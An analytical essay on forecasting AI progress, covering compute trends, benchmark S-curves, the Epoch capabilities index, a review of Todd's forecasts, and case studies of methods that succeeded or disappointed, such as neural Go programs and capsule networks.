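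Forethought has a good argument against an elasticity near zero. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress does not seem to have slowed. However, scale-dependent methods make measured progress look faster as training runs grow, which could hide a slowdown in discovery.

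Evidence from 2026 has not resolved the question. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute mixed, and Cunningham and colleagues describe Whitfill and Wu's findings as inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu suggest giving research teams random amounts of compute and labour and comparing their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

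Copying other people's methods seems to save less experimenting than one might expect. Epoch AI found that final training runs used less than half of the research and development compute at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, as well as at OpenAI.

### AI systems as researchers

AI systems already do part of this work. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers, surveyed for the April 2026 release of Claude Mythos Preview, estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated 1.4 to 2 times. People tend to overestimate such gains, but other evidence also suggests that AI can contribute to research. In a comparison of decisions about AI research, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

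Cunningham's group calculated how much AI would have to help with research for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human labour. They measured ability with Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. Each extra point would have to make research about 15% more productive. The fourfold gain at Anthropic, if real, came with a rise of about 16 points, or about 9% per point. At that rate, AI's help would offset only part of the effect of a freeze. The figure is very rough, and the group thinks the true gain per point has been rising.

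The kind of research also matters. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, the task used in the nanoGPT speedrun. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while further spending on people kept producing gains. Speedups on a fixed training run are easy to check, so this task should suit AI agents better than inventing a successor to the Transformer, whose value might show only in large experiments.

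Using AI models to do research also takes compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total compute stopped growing, any further increase in the use of these models would take compute from experiments, training or services for customers, unless the models needed less compute to run.

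## Forecasting benchmark scores from compute and capability trends

Forecasters usually assume that compute will keep growing. To turn that growth into a score on a particular benchmark, they take three steps.

1. They project the training compute of the leading models to the date in question.
2. They convert the compute into a general capability score.
3. They convert the capability score into a percentage on the benchmark, using an S-shaped curve.

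Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide formulas for the last two steps:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

benchmark score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (capability − D)))

In the first formula, k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b rises as algorithms improve. D is the benchmark's difficulty, so a model whose capability equals D scores 50%. The steepness α is high when the questions are about equally hard, because a model that can answer some of them needs only slightly more capability to answer nearly all.

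### How steady growth can look like a jump

The S-curve is easiest to use in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Scores of 5%, 50% and 95% have log-odds of −2.94, 0 and 2.94. Under the two formulas, every tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by the same amount.

Suppose the log-odds of a benchmark score rise by 2 with each tenfold increase in compute, the best score today is 5%, and training compute grows 4.1-fold a year. Someone then finds a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 30. The base-10 logarithm of 30 is 1.48, so the log-odds rise by 2.95, from −2.94 to about 0, and the score goes from 5% to about 50% at once. Compute growth alone would have taken about 2.4 years to do this, because 4.1^2.4 is about 30.

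The table shows how much the same method would add at other dates.

| Date | Score from compute growth alone | Score with the method |
|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 0.5% | 8% |
| One year ago | 1.5% | 23% |
| Today | 5% | 50% |
| In one year | 15% | 77% |
| In two years | 38% | 92% |
| In four years | 88% | 99% |

The method is equivalent to multiplying compute by 30 in every row, but it adds 45 percentage points in the row for today and only about 8 in the row for two years ago. A big jump on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method is unusually important. The benchmark may just have been at the right level of difficulty when the method arrived.

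A forecaster who knew the curve could have used it to predict how much compute the old methods needed to reach 50%, but not when the new method would arrive and produce the jump.

The forecaster has to know how steep the curve is. The same method would raise the score to 33% if the log-odds rose by 1.5 per tenfold increase in compute, and to 82% if they rose by 3. The steepness is hardest to estimate while every model still scores close to zero, which is also when a forecast would be most useful. Ho and colleagues think this has probably led them to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

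### One scale for models and benchmarks

A single benchmark covers only a short stretch of progress, because early models score almost nothing on it and later ones get nearly everything right. Ho and colleagues, at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, used 1,324 scores from 179 models to link 38 benchmarks through models tested on several of them. If models A and B were both tested on an easy benchmark, and B and C on a hard one, B's results make it possible to compare A with C.

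A program adjusts each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and steepness until the S-curves match the known scores as closely as possible. It does not use release dates or training compute. Only differences on the scale have meaning, so the group set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its steepness to 1.

On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. The best models have improved by about 0.55 a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. From three generations of Meta's Llama models, the group estimated k at 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.39 to capability. They found that better algorithms added about 0.30 a year. That leaves 0.25 for compute, which would imply that training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. The split is very uncertain, since estimates of yearly algorithmic progress ranged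 from no gain to a 50-fold gain.

The curves fit the known scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, they account for 81% of the variation on average. But the curves were fitted to those same scores, so this is weak evidence of how well they forecast new ones.

Ho and colleagues report one test of a forecast made by extending the trend. As the worst case, they chose a forecast made in September 2024, just before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. It would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They also warn that extending the line "doesn't account for the drivers of the trend". Progress could fall below the trend if compute grows more slowly, or rise above it if AI systems help with AI research.

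### Whether reasoning models changed the slope

Epoch AI's capabilities index uses the same method with different units. It puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit of the original scale is about 24 points, and a rate of 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year.

The capability trend has clearly steepened. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that record-setting reasoning models had gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. Ho and colleagues also found that progress sped up in April 2024, with the yearly gain rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units. Their method detected an acceleration in 38% of artificial datasets that had none, but a false alarm is unlikely here because Epoch AI's newer data show the same faster pace.

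Reasoning models could still be the cause, even though the first ones came out five months after April 2024, because the method may have made the date too early. Epoch AI's two trend lines are almost 5 points apart in September 2024, so scores jumped as well as starting to rise faster. A fitted line that can bend but not jump has to start bending before the jump to reach the higher level.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later data. On three of four measures, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best. Several curves that accelerate smoothly did nearly as well. Those three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers during training. The fourth, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models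 only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, but it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. More inference compute, more reinforcement learning and longer written reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, so the trends don't show how much each contributed.

Faster hardware growth does not explain the change. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. These figures cover all AI chips, and the compute used in the largest training runs may have grown at a different rate. Still, someone forecasting from chip supply alone would have expected progress to slow at about the time it sped up.

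Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the newest record on the index, 174, in November 2026. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models gives 168 for that date, with a 90% range of 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 is about five months ahead of the trend but still at the top of the range. Epoch AI also changed its calculation that month, which moved the scores of stronger models by about one point on average. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so the calculation needs a cut-off, and Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the new version is sensitive to this choice.

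Other evidence suggests a second acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR found a 1.9-fold speedup on Anthropic's own version of the index. METR thinks AI probably drove much of the gain but has no decisive evidence. Globaia reports that the estimate includes unreleased models, so outsiders can't easily check it.

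All of these slopes are open to the objection that the distance between two index scores depends on modelling assumptions. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ for this reason. A rise from 130 to 140 may not be the same amount of progress as a rise from 150 to 160, so "twice as fast" means little outside the index. This matters less for forecasting benchmark scores, which only requires the relationship between the index and those scores to stay the same.

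### Whether a trend allows for the next method

By Ho's central estimates, more than half of the yearly gain of 0.55 comes from better algorithms. Anyone who extends the trend line is therefore already assuming that new methods will keep arriving at the usual rate, and adding the expected gain from the next method would count it twice.

How safe this assumption is depends on how much each new method improves efficiency. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that algorithms make training about six times more efficient each year, or about 36 times over two years. That gain could come from twelve small improvements a year, each multiplying efficiency by 1.16, or from one 36-fold improvement every two years.

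Suppose the improvements arrive at random. Over two years, the small ones will combine for a gain of between 17-fold and 75-fold about two-thirds of the time. For the large ones, the chances of none and of exactly one arriving in that time are 37% each, and the chance of two or more is 26%. In the earlier example, where compute growth alone takes the score from 5% to 38% in two years, the small improvements would usually bring it to between 88% and 96%. With large improvements, the score would be 38% if none arrived and 93% if one did. The long-run trend is the same in both cases, but a two-year forecast is useful only when the improvements are small.

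The history of language models may be closer to the second case. Gundlach and colleagues attributed 88% of the efficiency gains up to 2023 to the Transformer and the correction of Kaplan's rule. But much of that gain built up gradually as compute grew, which would make the trend smoother than one would expect from so few inventions.

Unlike large steps, a change in slope does not average out over a long enough period. If Epoch AI's line for models without reasoning had continued to November 2026, it would have reached about 146, while the line for reasoning models reached 168. The initial step accounts for about 5 points of this 22-point gap, and the steeper slope accounts for the other 17. A forecaster who foresaw reasoning models in 2024 but treated them as a single gain of the kind Epoch AI has estimated would still have missed most of the gap.

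The trend is most likely to fail when a method introduces a new way to use compute, as reasoning models did with reinforcement learning and long answers. The failure can also go unnoticed, as with Yamashita's forecast for Go, which was nearly right only because neural networks made up for a slowdown.

### Todd's forecast for FrontierMath

Forecasters can allow for a change of slope by predicting a pace between the old one and the new one. The writer Benjamin Todd often did this in 2025, when it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked how his forecasts had turned out.

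In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and predicted scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. He expected the best model to reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also expected 23% by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025. His forecasts for both benchmarks were higher than most of the panel's.

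In March 2025 he wrote that pre-training, reinforcement learning, inference compute and the software that lets models act as agents would all keep producing progress through 2028. So far they have, but he made mistakes in predicting what benchmark scores this progress would produce.

Todd says he erred by compromising between the old and new trends and by not fully appreciating how scores rise along the curve. If a certain amount of progress takes a score from 2% to 4%, the same amount later takes it from 10% to about 20%, not 12%. In log-odds, the rise from 2% to 4% is 0.71 and the rise from 10% to 20% is 0.81, while the rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.20.

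The compromise between trends is too small to explain the miss on FrontierMath. The midpoint of 6 and 14 index points a year is 10, and the true pace of 14 was only 1.4 times as fast. Todd's figures for 2026 and 2030 imply that the log-odds would rise by about 1 a year, but they rose by about 4 a year between the end of 2025 and September 2026. Most of the error must come from the shape of the curve, or from mathematics improving faster than other subjects.

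Another of his forecasts supports this. He predicted that by the end of 2026, AI agents would complete six-hour tasks 80% of the time, while most of the panel expected three-hour tasks. Agents passed three hours in April, and he thinks they are on track to reach six. He did not need an S-curve for this forecast because task length has no ceiling.

Using the formula might not have prevented his error. Epoch AI's data include two small versions of GPT-5, one with an index score of 138.8 that got 8% on FrontierMath and one with 142.0 that got 19%. An S-curve through those two points gives 94% at an index score of 155, the record at the end of 2025, when the best FrontierMath score was 40%. Two small models are a poor basis for a curve, but someone forecasting in August 2025 could have made an error this large in either direction.

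Forecasting is difficult partly because a single capability score hides differences between subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model scored 166 on the overall index at release, 170 on the mathematics benchmarks and 164 on software engineering. Ho and colleagues had already found that Claude models did better on coding, and worse on a benchmark that uses images, than expected from their overall capability. A forecast for a mathematics benchmark should therefore use the trend in mathematics, though fewer scores are available to estimate it.

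Todd's review covers only a few forecasts, and he scored them himself. The results fell within his stated ranges for three of his five formal forecasts, and the other two forecasts were much too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that the field has few resolved forecasts for checking its methods, and that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years.

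Even a correct benchmark forecast may not predict how well AI does other work. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027, partly because he expected it to be much worse at making new discoveries than at solving problems with known answers. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. In office work, however, AI did worse than benchmark scores might suggest. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two models at the top of the index on tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and neither met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee.

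## Forecasting when a method not yet in use will start to work

Forecasters can extend a trend line only for methods that already produce results. For a method that still performs worse than the alternatives, they have to rely on indirect signs to predict when it will succeed.

### Four signals

Past cases suggest four signals that a method is getting close.

1. It works on an easier version of the task. LeCun's network read digits long before AlexNet recognised photographs.
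2. Its advantage over the best rival grows with scale, even if it is still behind.
3. The base model's success rate nears the level at which learning can start. This applies only to learning by trial and error, where a group of answers that are all wrong teaches the model nothing.
4. Several groups converge on the method independently.

Only the growth of a method's advantage with scale is enough by itself to forecast a date. Suppose a method needs four times its rival's compute at 10^18 FLOP and twice as much at 10^20. If the pattern continues, the two will be level at 10^22. A laboratory that can use 10^20 FLOP today, and whose compute budget grows 4.1-fold a year, will reach that level in 3.3 years.

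The other signals only make success more likely. A simple way to turn them into dates is to assume that the method has the same chance of succeeding every year, and that good signals raise this chance.

| Median wait | Chance of success per year | 10% chance of success within | 90% chance of success within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 11% | 11 months | 20 years |
| 3 years | 21% | 5 months | 10 years |
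| 18 months | 37% | 3 months | 5 years |

If affordable compute is the only sign that a method will soon work, a median forecast of six years is about right, since the median lag in the nine cases compared earlier was five to eight years. Other good signs might halve that forecast, but the range covering 80% of the probability would still be almost ten years wide.

### Go at the end of 2014

Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, who had worked on the Go program Fuego, reported in *Go-bot, Go* (July 2014) that the best programs matched the best humans on the small 9-by-9 board. Fuego had beaten Chou Chun-hsun, a top professional, on that board in 2009 without a handicap. On the full board, Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional only with a four-stone handicap. The researchers expected programs to reach the top eventually, but they gave no date and noted that progress had slowed.

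So tree search had worked on an easier version of the game for five years. The two papers on move prediction published that December supplied the neural networks, and larger networks played far better. Maddison and colleagues' ten-layer network predicted 55% of moves in its training games and 54.5% in new ones, so it was not memorising the training games, and a bigger network would probably do better still. The expert's move was among their best network's ten highest-ranked moves 94% of the time, so a search could ignore most of the 250 or so legal moves. Clark and Storkey thought that pattern recognition might be the missing element in Go programs.

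But the first attempt to combine a network with tree search produced a program only about as strong as Pachi, a free program that was weaker than Crazy Stone. With 100,000 playouts per move, Maddison's combined program beat the network alone in 87% of games, a lead of about 330 Elo points. Pachi, with the same number of playouts, beat the network alone in 89% of games, a lead of about 360. However, the combined program had gained about 200 points from a tenfold increase in playouts, so more hardware would help.

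The base model's success rate is almost no help in forecasting when a method will start to work in Go. When a program plays a copy of itself, one side wins every game, so the program has something to learn from however badly it plays.

Other groups' work gave forecasters a good signal, since Maddison's team learned of the Edinburgh work only after finishing its own. Two of the Maddison team's four members worked at DeepMind, which Google had bought that January, so a forecaster could also have guessed that funding was coming. Brundage mentions that game-AI experts at a gathering around this time generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress.

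In May 2014, a commenter on the blog post *The Mystery of Go* (2014), which quoted Coulom's ten-year forecast, asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning on Go, and added that this would not match the best programs. AlphaGo, which used both methods, beat Fan Hui seventeen months later.

A careful forecaster could have started from the four-stone gap. At the long-run rate of one stone a year, programs would close it by the end of 2018, and at half that rate by the end of 2022. The results on scale and the interest from several groups justified an earlier date, perhaps a median of three years. The 80% range would have run from mid-2015 to the end of 2024, with a 24% chance of success by March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. With a median of six years, the chance would have been 13%. AlphaGo's win should have been only a moderate surprise with either median,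 though the shorter one is easier to choose in hindsight.

### Reasoning models at the end of 2022

By the end of 2022, the best evidence on base models came from Google's Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) tested PaLM and Minerva on MATH, a collection of 12,000 school mathematics problems much harder than those in GSM8K.

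| Weights | PaLM | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% |

If every problem were equally hard, a success rate of 8.8% would produce both right and wrong answers in 77% of groups of 16, and a rate of 33.6% would do so in nearly all of them. Real problems differ in difficulty, so the true shares would be lower, but by June 2022 there were already plenty of mixed groups to learn from.

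In the table, the smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM with roughly a fiftieth of the training compute. Someone forecasting from compute alone, by plotting PaLM's scores against its size, would have expected small models to reach that level much later than they did.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) also tested the method directly, on easier problems. It applied the loop from *STaR* to a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. In each round, the model wrote 96 solutions to every GSM8K problem. Its error rate fell from 41.5% to 23.5%, with the most common of 96 answers counted as its answer in both cases.

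However, training the same model on human-written solutions gave 22.3%, so reinforcement learning had not yet beaten the best alternative. Its advantage was that it needed only five worked examples and a list of final answers, while the alternative needed about 7,000 full solutions. People have written far fewer solutions to very hard problems than to easy ones.

It was unclear whether the benefit grew with scale. The loop had improved DeepMind's model by 18 percentage points and the much smaller GPT-J by 8. In log-odds, however, GPT-J gained more, at 1.3 compared with 0.8 for DeepMind's model. Both comparisons are rough because only the DeepMind figures are based on the most common of many answers.

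In Uesato's results, about 20% of the model's correct answers also contained a mistake in the reasoning, compared with 11% after training on human solutions. DeepSeek later tried checking every step and abandoned it, though a reader could reasonably have concluded from these figures that it was the most promising approach.

Several groups were working on similar ideas. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes a follow-up to *STaR* in which models improved without an answer key, by training on reasoning that agreed with most of their other attempts. But the groups were hardly independent. Uesato's team took its method from Zelikman and colleagues, and Yuhuai Wu co-wrote both the *STaR* and Minerva papers.

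A careful forecaster could have concluded that this kind of training already worked on school mathematics and that the best base models were good enough for harder problems. It was still unclear whether the training would beat imitating human solutions. A median of three years again seems reasonable, with an 80% range from mid-2023 to the end of 2032 and a one-in-three chance of success by September 2024, when o1 appeared. The signals were much less useful for predicting how large the jump would be. Minerva could write at most 512 tokens per answer, so nobody outside the laboratories had seen what a model could do with thousands.

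Most people who made forecasts at the time were more pessimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, forecasters with strong track records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that in late 2021 Paul Christiano put the chance at 8% and Eliezer Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Predicting this was harder than predicting whether reasoning models would work, because the forecasters also had to judge how far the method would advance in three years.

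### Predicting abilities that appear suddenly

In related work, researchers study when a known kind of model will gain a new ability as it grows. In 2022 Jason Wei and others reported that language models score no better than chance on some tasks until they reach a certain size, and then improve quickly. They called these abilities emergent. Rylan Schaeffer and others replied in 2023 that the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers.

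Their argument is easy to see with a ten-token answer that counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model's accuracy on each token rises from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90%, its score on whole answers goes from 0.6% to 2.8%, 11% and 35%. The score seems to jump suddenly, although accuracy on each token has risen evenly.

This explains many of the jumps but not all of them. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) still found a sudden rise on two multiple-choice tests when they measured the probability the model gave to the right answer, which can change smoothly. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise attributes many jumps to the choice of measure or to a mixture of tasks, and others to real transitions in what the model has learned.

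Snell's group also found a way to predict the jumps. When researchers fine-tune models on a task, by training them a little further on examples of it, the ability appears in weaker models than it otherwise would. The more examples they use, the weaker the model can be. The group measured this effect for different numbers of examples and extended the curve down to the few that fit in a prompt. This gives the training loss at which a model that hasn't been fine-tuned should begin to succeed.

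They fitted the curve to models with 3 billion weights, which had essentially not yet acquired the abilities, and checked it on models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true loss. An error of that size can still correspond to a large difference in model size. By the group's own conversion for Meta's LLaMA 2 models, a difference of 0.15 in loss separates a model with 70 billion weights from one with 325 billion.

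The method could forecast across about a 4-fold increase in training compute on two tasks and about a 2-fold increase on the others. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, that gives between five months and a year of warning. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from models with a thousandth of its compute, but only for abilities that the smaller models already had.

Snell and colleagues warn that their predictions may fail for models with a different design or kind of training, which seriously limits how well they can forecast new methods. For example, they predicted that LLaMA 2 would start to solve a set of hard programming problems at about 325 billion weights. A new training method could give a much smaller model the same ability, and the curve would not predict this. Fine-tuning is still a useful test of a base model because it shows how close the model is to the success rate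 at which learning by trial and error can begin.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, instead looked inside models during training to forecast when they would learn a simple kind of copying. If "Marie Curie" occurs early in a text and "Marie" occurs again later, the model predicts "Curie". The parts of a Transformer that do this are called induction heads. Before they form, another part learns to look at the previous token, and Howe used this as an early warning.

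Howe trained 30 small Transformers that differed only in their random starting weights. They learned to copy after between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps. The precursor appeared about 975 steps before that and predicted almost perfectly which models would learn first. The training loss predicted the order equally well, but only about 50 steps ahead, when the ability was in practice already arriving.

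Howe first predicted when copying would begin by adding 975 steps to the step at which the precursor formed. This rule worked in two blind tests, in which he fixed it before training the new models. It failed when he halved the learning rate, which made the gap more than twice as long. A ratio worked better, because across 80 runs copying began at about 1.19 times the step at which the precursor formed. If the precursor forms at step 5,000, copying should begin near step 5,950, with a range from 5,550 to 6,800. The ratio then passed a blind test on five new models.

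The precursor could also give false alarms. Howe designed an artificial language in which looking at the previous token was useful even without copying, and trained ten models that could not learn to copy. The precursor appeared in all ten. Counting it only when copying also improved slightly at the same time removed every false alarm.

Howe states that none of this is established for frontier models. Researchers know of no precursor for most of the abilities that worry them, and a laboratory that trains one enormous model has no similar runs to calibrate on. The warning also comes during a training run, so it can't help anyone decide whether to start one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment written for governments, says that experts disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. This disagreement is unsurprising, since successful predictions have been limited to small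 models or to a few months of compute growth.

### Methods that were expected to flourish and did not

The four signals are useful only if they are weaker for methods that fail. Three disappointments allow a rough check.

In 2007 Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, predicted that computers would beat the best Go players in about ten years. He favoured the search method that had won at chess and did not expect Monte Carlo methods to play a significant part, according to *The Mystery of Go*. He was right about the date but wrong about the method, much as Moravec was in his forecast for AI as a whole. Hsu's method had already mastered chess, an easier game, but faster processors had done little for Go programs in the years before 2006, so the gains from more compute were a poor basis for a forecast.

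Neural Turing machines, which DeepMind introduced in October 2014, combine a neural network with a separate memory that it learns to read and write. After training on sequences of up to 20 items, one could copy sequences of 120 with few mistakes, while an LSTM failed soon after 20. Facebook researchers published a similar idea, memory networks, in the same month. By 2016 a successor from DeepMind could find routes on a map of the London Underground. A forecaster would have seen success on easy tasks and two strong groups working in parallel, but no evidence that the advantage grew on large practical tasks such as translation. The machines also processed their input one step at a time, which made them as awkward to train on GPUs as LSTMs.

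Earlier networks that learned to read from and write to a memory partly anticipated the Transformer, which also finds information by comparing a query with stored keys but drops the learned writing. Someone who predicted that memory lookup would succeed would have been right, even though the full design was not what succeeded.

Capsule networks failed more clearly. Geoffrey Hinton had argued for years that convolutional networks throw away too much information about where the parts of an object are. In 2017 he, Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst published a network that keeps this information in small groups of units called capsules. It had an error rate of only 0.25% on handwritten digits and was good at separating digits that overlapped. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, seven of these networks together had an error rate of 10.6%, while a single residual network had reached 6.97%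 two years earlier. The advantage disappeared as the pictures became more complicated. Hinton's team wrote that the approach probably needed many more small insights. Many researchers then took up capsules, but they were following a famous paper. Hinton's supporters can still argue that capsules never had a fair test, because they run so badly on GPUs.

| Method and date | Easier version | Advantage grows with scale | Base success rate | Several groups |
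|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess-style search for Go, 2007 | Yes, in chess | No | Does not apply | No |
| Neural Turing machines, 2014–2016 | Yes | Not shown | Does not apply | Yes |
| Capsule networks, 2017 | Yes | No | Does not apply | Mostly followers |
| Networks with tree search for Go, 2014 | Yes, for the search | Yes | No information | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning, 2022 | Yes | Unclear | High enough | Partly independent |

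Success on an easier version of the task was present in all five cases, so by itself it should hardly change a forecast. Convergence between groups is only slightly more informative, since neural Turing machines had it too and still disappointed. Growth with scale best separates the successes from the disappointments. It was clearly present only for Go in 2014, and clearly absent for two of the three disappointments. However, a forecaster who required it would have missed reasoning models, where the high success rate of the base models was the better sign. Five cases chosen in hindsight are far too few to quantify how reliable any of these signs is. But a laboratory can test for growth with scale at any time by running a method and its best rival at three or four sizes on the task that matters.
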